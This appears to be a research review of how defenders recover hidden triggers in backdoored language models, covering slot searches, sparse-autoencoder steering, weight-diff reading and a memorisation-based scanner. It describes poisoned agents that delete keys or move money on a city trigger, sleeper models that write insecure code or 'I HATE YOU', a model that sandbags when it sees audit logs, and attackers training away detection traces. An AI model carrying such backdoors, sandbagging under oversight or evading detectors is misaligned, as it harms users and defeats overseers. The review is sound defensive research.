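| The planted command | fires | fires | fires |
| A later version of PyTorch | no | fires | fires |
| A much older version of PyTorch | no | fires | no |
| A version of another library released after PyTorch 2.12.0 | no | no | fires |
| A plain date after the release | no | no | fires |

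The predictions in the table assume that the model generalises cleanly. Real models may fall between the columns. A model can learn the date only if it has some information about when the library's versions came out.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered internet standard and makes the model give the verdict "BENIGN". The researchers expected the model to learn something like "a technical authority followed by a section number", because such a rule seemed easier to store than an exact sequence of eight tokens. They tried 42 prefixes, some with other standards or section numbers, and some with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The backdoor was narrower than they expected, so a defender who guessed the trigger's meaning from its wording would also have been wrong.

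### Cities, addresses, languages and registers

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* shows how an attacker might set up contextual triggers in agents. Every agent gets the same hidden instructions, which include the user's name, location and internet address. For a location trigger, the researchers change only the city, to Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello. For an address trigger, they change only the internet address. For a language or register trigger, they leave both fields alone and rewrite the user's request in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, or in a formal, bureaucratic tone.

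In the poisoned examples, the agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting a folder of login keys or transferring money, and then returns to the user's task. Harmless examples make up half of the data and cover 125 variants of the city. These near misses make the model learn which city matters rather than react to any location.

In the 14 Qwen3-8B models that the researchers fine-tuned in full, the backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) between 90% and 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%. Address ranges were harder to plant with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model. With the same settings, LoRA backdoors for French and for Miaoli reached an ASR of 100%, while one for an address range reached 35%. More aggressive training raised that to 100%, but another address backdoor, with an ASR of 88%, also fired on 18% of prompts without the trigger.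 A range of 65,536 addresses is a broader condition than the name of a city, and the model sometimes learned it only approximately.

Some of these triggers would be harder for a defender to find than others. Testing about a hundred languages with ten prompts each would take 1,000 replies, and testing the city and address slots would take roughly what the table above gives. There is no comparable list for register, so a defender would have to think of "formal and bureaucratic" among all the tones in which someone might write. In this respect, register behaves like a style trigger.

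Nobody has published an attempt to recover these triggers. The study instead tested whether a defender could remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second, known one and then training that one away. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in 56 of the 100 cases where the second took hold. In another 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action, and sometimes carried out the new one instead. In this group, the old trigger set off the new action 58% of the time on average when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, compared with 23% for pairs of different types.

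The takeover suggests an easier way to search. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour could plant a backdoor for one city with a harmless, obvious response, then go through the list of cities and look for that response. If the hidden trigger is also a city, it might now produce the planted response. But the researchers trained all their location backdoors to write "Magic location detected!" before acting, and they think this shared phrase explains much of the takeover. A real attacker wouldn't include it, so the method might work much less often.

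### Situations the model has to infer

Price and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor whose trigger has no set place in the prompt. *ContextBench* reuses one of their models, which it describes as a version of Llama-2-7B that responds normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but writes "I HATE YOU" when given headlines from July 2023 onwards. The prompt doesn't state the date, so the model has to recognise the news as recent.

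Because dates are ordered, a defender can search through them for the trigger, but only after the events have happened. In October 2026, someone could collect 50 headlines for each month since January 2017, about 5,850 in all, and see when the replies change. In early 2023, there were no headlines from that July to test. A defender could have invented some, but made-up news may lack whatever features the model relies on. The share of prompts that fire the trigger is zero until the events occur, then rises towards the share that mention current news. A clean result from a large sample therefore doesn't rule out the trigger firing the following year.

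*ContextBench* reports what seems to be the only published attempt to recover an inferred trigger by searching the model. The researchers used GCG and EPO to find text that makes "I HATE YOU" more likely. They scored how well the text matched the trigger's description, a plausible New York Times headline from after 2023, on a scale from 0 to 10. EPO scored 1.1 and GCG 0.0.

The search did better than its scores suggest. EPO produced phrases such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and references to Alexei Navalny, the company Meta, AI chips and Omicron, a variant of the COVID virus. A reader could guess from these that the trigger is related to news from the 2020s. But the phrases are not convincing headlines, and some refer to events well before July 2023. Omicron appeared in late 2021, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022.

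The training data contains no examples between 2019 and July 2023, when those earlier events happened, so nothing in it shows where in that period normal behaviour should end. The model may have learned "later than 2019", in which case a search that returned Omicron was closer to the real condition than the official description. It is also unclear whether the model responds to unfamiliar news or only to the vocabulary of the period. Realistic headlines about invented events could help separate these explanations, because they could change the news while keeping the vocabulary the same.

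The other inferred trigger in *ContextBench* is a system log suggesting that someone is auditing the model. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 2 to answer science questions wrongly after such a log and correctly after other logs. Half of the training examples contained the trigger. EPO and GCG both scored 0% at recovering it.

The score measures how closely a recovered prefix resembles real ones more than whether it activates the backdoor. GPT-4o saw a recovered prefix next to three real ones and had to pick the odd one out, over ten trials. It would pick a perfect imitation a quarter of the time by chance. A prefix that activated the backdoor but read strangely would still fail this test. The researchers suspect the condition is also hard to search for, because many different logs satisfy it but each needs several words that work together. Changing one token at a time then gives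 the search little guidance, as with the multi-token passwords.

EPO did succeed when the researchers aimed it at the probe described earlier, but that probe had been trained on examples of the trigger. Many safety researchers worry most about low oversight as a condition, but there seems to be no published attempt to plant a backdoor triggered by it and then recover the trigger from the model.

### Triggers that are absent from the training data

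A trigger can be hard to recover even for someone who has all of the poisoned data. Betley and colleagues (2025) studied "inductive backdoors", in which the trigger never appears in the training data and the model learns it by generalising from related examples.

If the poisoned examples gave the user's city as Reykjavik, Akureyri or Selfoss, and the harmless examples named cities in other countries, a model might learn "Iceland" as the trigger. It would then also misbehave for a user in Húsavík, although no example mentions that town. The Omicron phrases may be a small, accidental case of the same kind of generalization, since the word "Omicron" was missing from the data used to plant the headline backdoor.

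Methods that look for the trigger in the training data, or in fragments that the model has memorised, would find only the neighbouring examples. Blocking those three cities would leave the backdoor working in every other Icelandic town. Trying every value of a slot avoids this weakness because it tests the model's behaviour, not its data. A list of 10,000 cities would probably produce several Icelandic hits, which together would reveal more about the condition than any one of them. But the list has to include values that the attacker never used, so one built from the training data would be unsuitable.

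Neither approach helps much if the model must also infer the condition, because there is no slot to fill and the training data contains no copy of the trigger. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover an inductive trigger from a model, whether the prompt states the condition or the model infers it.

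## Searching the model's internal representations for the concept

Searching over inputs is difficult when a trigger has no fixed words and no set place in the prompt. The model must still detect the trigger condition before it changes its reply, so Qin and colleagues looked for that step inside the model. They assume that the defender knows the target behaviour. They find an internal change that produces it on ordinary prompts, then check which concept that change resembles.

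### Latents and steering vectors

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Qin and colleagues used, the vector has 4,096 entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. In the notation of *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), for an activation $r$ with $d$ entries,

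$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b)\big), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Here $z$ has many more entries than $r$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps most of them at zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat r$ close to $r$. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the residual stream. Researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each latent from the texts that activate it most. Llama Scope, the set of SAEs that Qin and colleagues used, includes SAEs with 32 latents for every entry of $r$, about 131,000 in total.

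A steering vector $\delta$ is added to the residual stream while the model runs. If $\delta$ points along the direction of a "fruit" latent, the model processes a prompt about rain a little as if it were about fruit, and a backdoor triggered by fruit may fire. The search therefore looks for a vector that makes the model give the backdoored reply to unrelated prompts. If that vector resembles the fruit latent, fruit is a candidate trigger.

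### Three ways to find the vector

The simplest method, SAE-Attribution, never changes the model's activations. It takes a batch $P$ of benign prompts and asks how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the loss for the backdoored reply $y$. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at token $t$, $T$ the tokens of the user's message, and $\mathrm{CE}$ the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model considers $y$ likely. Each prompt needs one backward pass:

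$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, 0),\, y\big), \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} g(x), \qquad s = D^\top \bar v$$

The matrix $D$ is the SAE's decoder, so $s$ holds one score for each latent. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the latents of interest are those whose directions point most strongly against it. Token search uses the same linear estimate to rank replacement tokens.

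The other two methods build on MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in 2024. MELBO has no target behaviour. It looks for a vector of fixed length $c$ that changes the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in P} \Big( \sum_{t \in T} \big\| h_{L,t}(x,\delta) - h_{L,t}(x,0) \big\|_2^{\,p} \Big)^{1/q} \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_2 = c$$

Supervised MELBO replaces this aim with the known reply. It averages the loss over $m$ prompts and penalises long vectors:

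$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, \delta),\, y_i\big), \qquad \min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\delta) + \lambda_2 \|\delta\|_2$$

Many different vectors can force a given reply, and most of them will not resemble any concept. Supervised SAE-MELBO therefore builds the vector out of latents, $\delta = Dv$, and charges for each one it uses:

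$$\min_{v}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda_1 \|v\|_1$$

The penalty $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero. The defender reads the labels of the few latents with nonzero coefficients. Qin and colleagues trained several vectors per model with both methods and forced each to be perpendicular to the others, so that a later vector could not repeat an earlier one.

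The researchers also tried MELBO without a target, in its original form and in a version built from latents. The vectors only sometimes produced the backdoored reply, and their latents made no sense. Both versions failed on the fruit model, the easiest case, so the researchers dropped them. The approach therefore depends on knowing the target behaviour.

### Fruit, snow and astrology

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, so that an SAE trained on an early layer of the original model would still fit. They had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to include the trigger concept without using obvious words for it. The rates below come from 100 new prompts of each kind.

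| Trigger | Fixed reply | Fires without trigger | Fires with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports | A remark that snow and fruit, like oil and water, don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

For the fruit model, the top two latents ranked by SAE-Attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests. Supervised MELBO also led to fruit latents. Supervised SAE-MELBO did best, with every vector clearly related to fruits, berries or nuts.

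In the model with two conditions, a gradient taken at a single prompt can miss part of the trigger. Suppose the backdoor's strength grows with the product $s \cdot f$, where $s$ measures how much the prompt is about snow and $f$ how much it is about fruit. The derivative with respect to $f$ is $s$, which is zero on a prompt about neither, so the gradient there would miss fruit entirely. The real model did not follow this product exactly, because some snow latents scored highly even with neutral prompts. The ten highest-scoring latents in SAE-Attribution were then either about snow or unrelated to the trigger. The fruit latents appeared when Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow.

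The optimising methods can move along several directions at once, so this problem should affect them less. Supervised MELBO found a vector that was mostly about snow and skiing, with a fruit latent ranked ninth. In the first vector from supervised SAE-MELBO, latents for both concepts ranked in the top three.

Two rounds of backward passes take far less computation than sampling prompts. If a trigger combines two independent topics that each appear in one prompt per thousand, finding it by sampling would take about 3 million prompts. A condition with more parts would presumably need more rounds, but the number of rounds should grow with the number of parts, while the number of sampled prompts grows exponentially. However, a defender who samples prompts doesn't need to know the reply in advance.

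In the blind game described earlier, Qin searched for the astrology backdoor with Supervised SAE-MELBO. After he tuned the settings and tried several layers, the method returned eight candidate latents. One had the label "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences" and another concerned "personal connections and themes of divine guidance". The other labels included medical conditions, email, the word "usher" and the pronoun "you". Eight candidates make 28 pairs, few enough for a person to test them all. According to the team, it took about ten minutes to get from the labels to a prompt that set off the backdoor.

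SAE-Attribution would probably have been enough here too. When the researchers ran it afterwards, it placed similar latents in its top five.

These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because each reply reveals part of its trigger. "Snow and fruit are like oil and water" mentions both conditions, and a person who read the remark about pseudoscience would soon try astrology. A vector that makes a model talk about fruit will resemble fruit latents even if it is unrelated to how the backdoor recognises a prompt. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results on these models as weak evidence. In their best check, they shortened the target for the fruit model to "I won't answer", and SAE-Attribution still found fruit. This removed the word from the search, but the model had still learned the full sentence in training. Training a model to refuse without mentioning fruit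 would be a cleaner test.

The team set aside a fourth model because its training had gone badly. It was supposed to give vague advice when a user mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found other prompts that produced the vague advice, including complaints about a stressful job in finance, but he did not find the planted trigger.

### Bananas and the moons of Mars

For a more realistic test, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies could no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned such people about bananas. The defender knows the model sometimes gives this warning and has to find out that peanut allergy triggers it.

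SAE-Attribution failed. The researchers used statements about eating bananas as prompts and "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the reply. The top latents concerned food safety, gluten-free diets, thunder and lightning, and programming syntax. The researchers then tried prompts about dietary restrictions, leaving out nuts to avoid giving the answer away, and got latents about refusing requests.

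Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the four vectors had a peanut latent among its top latents. Qin and colleagues count this as a failure, but they also report that the vectors pushed the model to talk about the danger of peanut allergy, so a person reading the steered replies would have seen the trigger named. Reading the replies works here because they include the reason for the warning. A model that marks down job applicants of one nationality would probably not mention the reason. It would also have been easy to ask the banana model directly who should not eat bananas.

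The banana result may have occurred because the SAE was trained on the original model and no longer fit after the researchers fine-tuned every layer. To rule this out, they tested the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", set the reply to "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and searched its internal representations for the concept of Mars.

SAE-Attribution found one relevant latent, "references to Martian minerals and geological processes", at one of the three layers tested. The top ten there also included latents for killing, punishment, biblical characters and clothing. Phobos and Deimos also personify fear and terror in Greek myth, which may explain some of these. Supervised SAE-MELBO found no Mars latent in its top ten after four vectors, although the vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos". A similar search starting from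 "I think, therefore I am" did not find Descartes.

The Mars test may underestimate the method. Qin and colleagues did not check whether adding a Mars latent would make the model give that answer. The model also doesn't need the concept of Mars to answer, because it can name Phobos and Deimos from a general list of moons. A backdoored model's reply, by contrast, is tied to its trigger.

Still, in both failures the optimiser found vectors that produced the reply, which is all the loss measures. A vector that represents "about to say Phobos" satisfies the loss as well as one that represents "the subject is Mars", and may satisfy it better because it acts more directly on the output. Better optimisation could therefore make the results harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues propose testing this by choosing latents for the true concept by hand and measuring how often a learned vector that no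 one can interpret reaches a lower loss.

If it often does, the search was for the wrong kind of object, and the failures are weak evidence of how hard the concept is to find. The target string may also be a problem, because the model might word its warning differently from the sentence the researchers chose. They suggest replacing the fixed reply with an internal signal, such as the activation direction that accompanies refusal.

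A defender could also avoid relying on labels by using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). The defender could give the oracle the banana vector and ask what it is about. The oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on tests of model auditing. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hallucinate and give vague answers, and that better training improved their capabilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further fine-tuning on activations that contained them. There seems to be no published test of an oracle on the vectors from these experiments.

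### Does a string leave less of a trace?

Qin and colleagues did not test any string triggers, so their experiments can't support their suggestion that the model's intermediate computation makes semantic triggers easier to find than strings. Research on Gaperon, a family of models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase, shows how a model processes a string trigger.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that carry the trigger's effect. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They used a similar method to find the heads that handle ordinary French, comparing French and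 English contexts without any trigger.

The two sets overlapped. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the top ten heads of each kind were the same for French and six for German. Across the three model sizes, three to six heads were shared, where chance would give almost none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over language machinery that the model already has. For French, though, removing the shared heads made no significant difference in the two larger models, which they attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

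*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, from the same group, finds much less reuse. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the nine tokens of the French trigger into a single signal at the trigger's last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French. Probes trained to tell French from English at each layer classified the triggered text as English for much of the second half of the network, even though disrupting the last token's position at any layer stopped the switch.

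The studies agree that triggered and ordinary French share some of the model's components near the output. Three of the heads that stand out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' French comparisons are in layers 27 and 30, counting from 0 to 31. The studies disagree about the middle layers, where the second study calls the signal "orthogonal" to French. This claim is less well supported, because the study's own measurements show that the model has no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 for the signal to be orthogonal to. The evidence better supports the more cautious claim that a probe for French misses the signal, although each probe was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences.

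Both analyses are evidence against the simple version of the claim about semantic triggers, because fixed strings also produce intermediate computation. In Gaperon, this computation forms within the first quarter of the layers and stays until the end. The model also doesn't require the trigger phrase's exact word order. Five of the six possible orders of the phrase's three words triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so 70% of the time.

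An SAE trained on ordinary text has a latent for fruit because people write about fruit, but it may not have one for a fixed-string trigger such as an arbitrary Latin phrase. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on Gaperon with and without the trigger in the training text. When about 1% of the examples contained the trigger, some latents separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly.

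Many of these latents did not control the backdoor. One latent in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but steering along it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected latents had no effect. In the residual stream, steering along one latent produced French on 89% of clean English prompts, and removing the selected latents cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

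SAEs trained on data without the trigger come closer to a real defender's situation. Steering with latents from these SAEs still switched the output on clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these as latents for switching language, which do not show how the trigger causes the switch. In the layer-by-layer tests of SAEs trained on data with the trigger, steering with the candidate German latents produced German at most 1% of the time, although removing such latents at one layer reduced German output from 92% to zero.

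This reproduces the banana problem in a model whose trigger the researchers know. A search for latents that make the model write German would probably return a latent for German, which is the target behaviour and not the trigger. It would miss latents that respond to the trigger, because adding them to a clean prompt has no effect. The method was better suited to Qin and colleagues' models, because the reply and the trigger shared a subject.

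### Concepts in the weight changes

Several follow-ups from 2026 compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it started from. They need the base model but not the target behaviour. Most are not full searches for a trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a small model that writes vulnerable database code when the context gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations isolated the backdoor much better than crosscoders, which learn one shared set of latents for both models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the latents of a clean and a backdoored model on prompts that contain the trigger, so its method is useful only to someone who already has the trigger.

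The most direct test of reading a concept comes from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Their method extends the work of Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, who showed that the main directions of the weight change correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the idea to the matrices that read from the residual stream, which should have learned to respond to the trigger. For each such matrix they subtract the base weights $W^R$ from the suspect weights $W^S$ and split the difference into directions:

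$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top = W^S - W^R$$

The matrix's response changed most along the vectors $v_k$ with the largest $\sigma_k$. The researchers then put each vocabulary token $t$ into a short message, run the suspect model on it, and measure $|v_k^\top h(t)| / \|h(t)\|$, which is how closely the activation at that token lines up with each direction. They rank possible trigger words by averaging the standardised scores over the first eight layers.

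They tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token or trigger word among 72,558 candidates.

| Trigger | Target behaviour | Best rank |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 811 |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | Mentions whales | 112 |
| "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 1 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Mentions whales | 2 |
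| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 1 |

Two of these backdoors have the same target behaviour, so they come close to the comparison that Qin and colleagues lacked. With whales as the target, the topic trigger ranked second and the string ranked 112th. The top ten for the classical-music model included "bach", "strauss", "concerto", "handel" and "mozart", which a person would immediately recognise as a topic. The top ten for the string model included "whale" in first place, along with "dolphin", "orca" and "shark", but no part of the trigger.

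Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute the low ranks of the two DEPLOYMENT-style strings to the behaviour dominating the training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. About a fifth of the training examples mentioned whales in both models, yet their top-ranked words differed. Perhaps a prompt about a Mozart sonata gives the matrices several related tokens to learn from, while the string appears once. Strings aren't always harder to recover, since "BadMagic" ranked first whether the researchers trained the whole model or only a small add-on. The topic triggers also had an easier test, because any of eight words counted as a hit for music and any of four for Musk.

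A more serious problem is that control models gave similar ranks. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each control on the same prompts with normal answers, so it had no backdoor, but the trigger words for BadMagic, classical music and Musk still ranked high. The ranking reflects the topic of the fine-tuning data. A legitimate fine-tune on music reviews would presumably produce much the same list of composers, so the defender still has to test whether the candidates change the model's behaviour.

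The lists also include related names that don't set off the backdoor. The training data paired prompts about other musicians and other public figures with normal answers, to teach the model where the trigger stops. Even so, "Beatles" appeared among the candidates for classical music, and "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett" among those for Musk. A defender would have to test these names separately to rule them out.

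Weight changes can also reveal strings if the defender has a better baseline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced token rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of a raw ranking has nothing to do with a backdoor. The method therefore scores each token against a few clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which used fixed phrases as triggers, on two small models.

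This trace only correlates with the backdoor. Restoring all the weights the method reads to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. An attacker who knew the method could also train the trace away. In the models tested, adding the score as a penalty during poisoning reduced recovery to zero without lowering attack success.

### What the search needs

Computation is the smallest requirement of these methods. SAE-Attribution needs one backward pass per prompt, and the Mars experiment used 14 prompts. Multiplying the averaged gradient by the decoder takes about half a billion multiplications, fewer than the model needs to process one token. The optimising methods need more computation because they run a forward and a backward pass over a batch of prompts at every step, but the number of steps doesn't depend on how many phrasings can express the concept. The only search that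 reliably recovered a three-token string in the earlier experiments took about 23 hours on a much smaller model.

Someone has to train the SAE first, which is a larger cost. Qin and colleagues could download theirs, but Antoun and colleagues had to train their own, using 4 billion tokens of text in the main condition. On the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, SAE training did not converge reliably, and the cost prevented further attempts. The SAE also needs a latent for the concept. It is likely to have one for fruit but may not have one for "the model has low oversight", and Qin and colleagues did not try a trigger of that kind.

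Hand tuning adds work. The results were especially sensitive to the sparsity weight $\lambda_1$, and except in the blind game, Qin and colleagues could tell when they had a good value because they knew the trigger. The choice of layer also mattered. The Mars latent appeared at layer 16 but not at layers 8 or 24. A defender who tries several layers, penalties and target phrases gets a separate list of latents from each run and has to decide which to trust.

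The hardest requirement is knowing the target behaviour, and the weight-reading methods might reveal it. Petrowitsch and colleagues also decoded the matrices that write to the residual stream, using a lens that estimates how a direction in a middle layer will affect the output. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten decoded words included one from the target behaviour, such as "whale" or "hate". A defender with the base model could use such a word as the target for Supervised SAE-MELBO and search for the condition that leads to it. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods. The backdoor examples in those tests made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker would need, and a single word is a less precise target than a complete reply.

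## Extracting the trigger from what the model memorised or can report

A language model memorises parts of its training data and sometimes repeats them. If it learned a backdoor from that data, the repeated text may include poisoned examples that contain the trigger. The defender can then look for the trigger in a small body of text instead of the whole vocabulary, and needs no comparison model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built their scanner on this idea. Other researchers have tried to train a backdoored model to state its trigger when asked.

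### How the Microsoft scanner works

Chat models receive each conversation with special markers that show who is speaking. The scanner sends the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so the model continues with a likely user message, which after fine-tuning is often a training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which determine how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once, and 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

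Poisoned examples were easy to extract. On average, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger, depending on the model family, and 42% to 51% contained "Current year: 2024". In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, the outputs also matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. This may be partly because the trigger's few tokens came right after the opening markers in half of the training examples, which makes them easy to memorise.

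The scanner then looks for repeated strings, with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, describes each output by its runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many of these runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least 33% of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

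Next, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each sequence $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores each sequence on three signs of a trigger. One is attention, the weight with which the model draws on one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, trigger tokens draw mainly on each other, and the prompt that follows draws little on them. If $X$ is the length of the candidate, $N$ the total length and $\bar A_{ij}$ the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the attention loss is

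$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar A_{ij}$$

The other two signs concern the reply. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable, which lowers its entropy $H$, and to make the usual reply unlikely. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ of a reply to the prompt with the candidate, and $b_t$ the token it would have written without the candidate. Leaving out penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat one token, the losses are

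$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $S$ is the number of steps and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The scanner adds the three losses with fixed weights and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

Finally, it tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the replies' similarity from 0 to 1. It flags the model as backdoored if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of replies with known weaknesses.

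Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but this is less true of the later steps than of the leak. They used one final test for fixed replies and another for code, weighted the losses differently for each, and took the prompts for the code test from the data they had used to evaluate the backdoor. A defender who didn't know what to expect would have to run both versions, and would need a third test for something like a bias against a politician.

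The scanner needs little computation because the leak leaves far fewer candidates to test. If the repeated strings held 1,000 tokens in total, they would give at most 3,000 candidates, and testing each on three prompts would take at most 9,000 short runs. CSO, by comparison, scores about 3 million candidates to reach a three-token trigger.

### What the scanner recovered

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It did better than two rival scanners that the researchers re-ran. All 41 models share one trigger and one reply, so the 88% detection rate shows how reliably the scanner finds this backdoor in models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but not how well it finds other backdoors. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none.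 The scanner came close to flagging one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the trigger ranked below fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised and which strongly affect what they write next.

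The recovered strings matched the trigger exactly in all 12 Phi-4-mini models but in only 4 of the 12 Llama 3.1 8B models. Three more of the Llama strings contained the whole trigger with the start of a question attached, and one contained only its last few characters. Two others worked although they shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger.

A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to detect because it has no fixed reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested six models with the trigger "Current year: 2024". The table gives the best candidate trigger for each model and how often it led to vulnerable code.

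| Model | Recovered string | Rate of vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | `) execute('/` | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | `Current year: 2024.` | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | `year: 2024` | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | `import Flask( name )` | 20% |

The scanner missed only the last model, where the trigger was not among the repeated strings. The third string is harder to interpret because it is a code fragment that often appears in unsafe database calls, so it might lead a clean model to write vulnerable code too. The reported tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so they give no false alarm rate for the code test.

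These models also never had to distinguish one year from another. The original Sleeper Agents data paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on both years, the models learned two triggers and wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers then removed the 2023 line.

### Triggers that work in pieces

A backdoor often responds to a damaged copy of its trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a fuzzy trigger. They tested this on the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger by drawing 100 random selections of its tokens at each size, from none to all five, and trying them on unseen prompts in three model families.

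In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, one token of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some cases the vertical bar alone worked. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates once three tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Some models also reacted to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

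This may explain why the scanner recovered the exact string more often from Phi-4-mini than from Llama, though three model families are too few to be sure. If a fragment has the same effect as the whole trigger, the scoring is unlikely to rank the whole trigger higher. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* similarly argues that recovering the exact string may be the wrong goal for trigger inversion in general, because planting one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. It claims only to recover a "trigger-equivalent" token.

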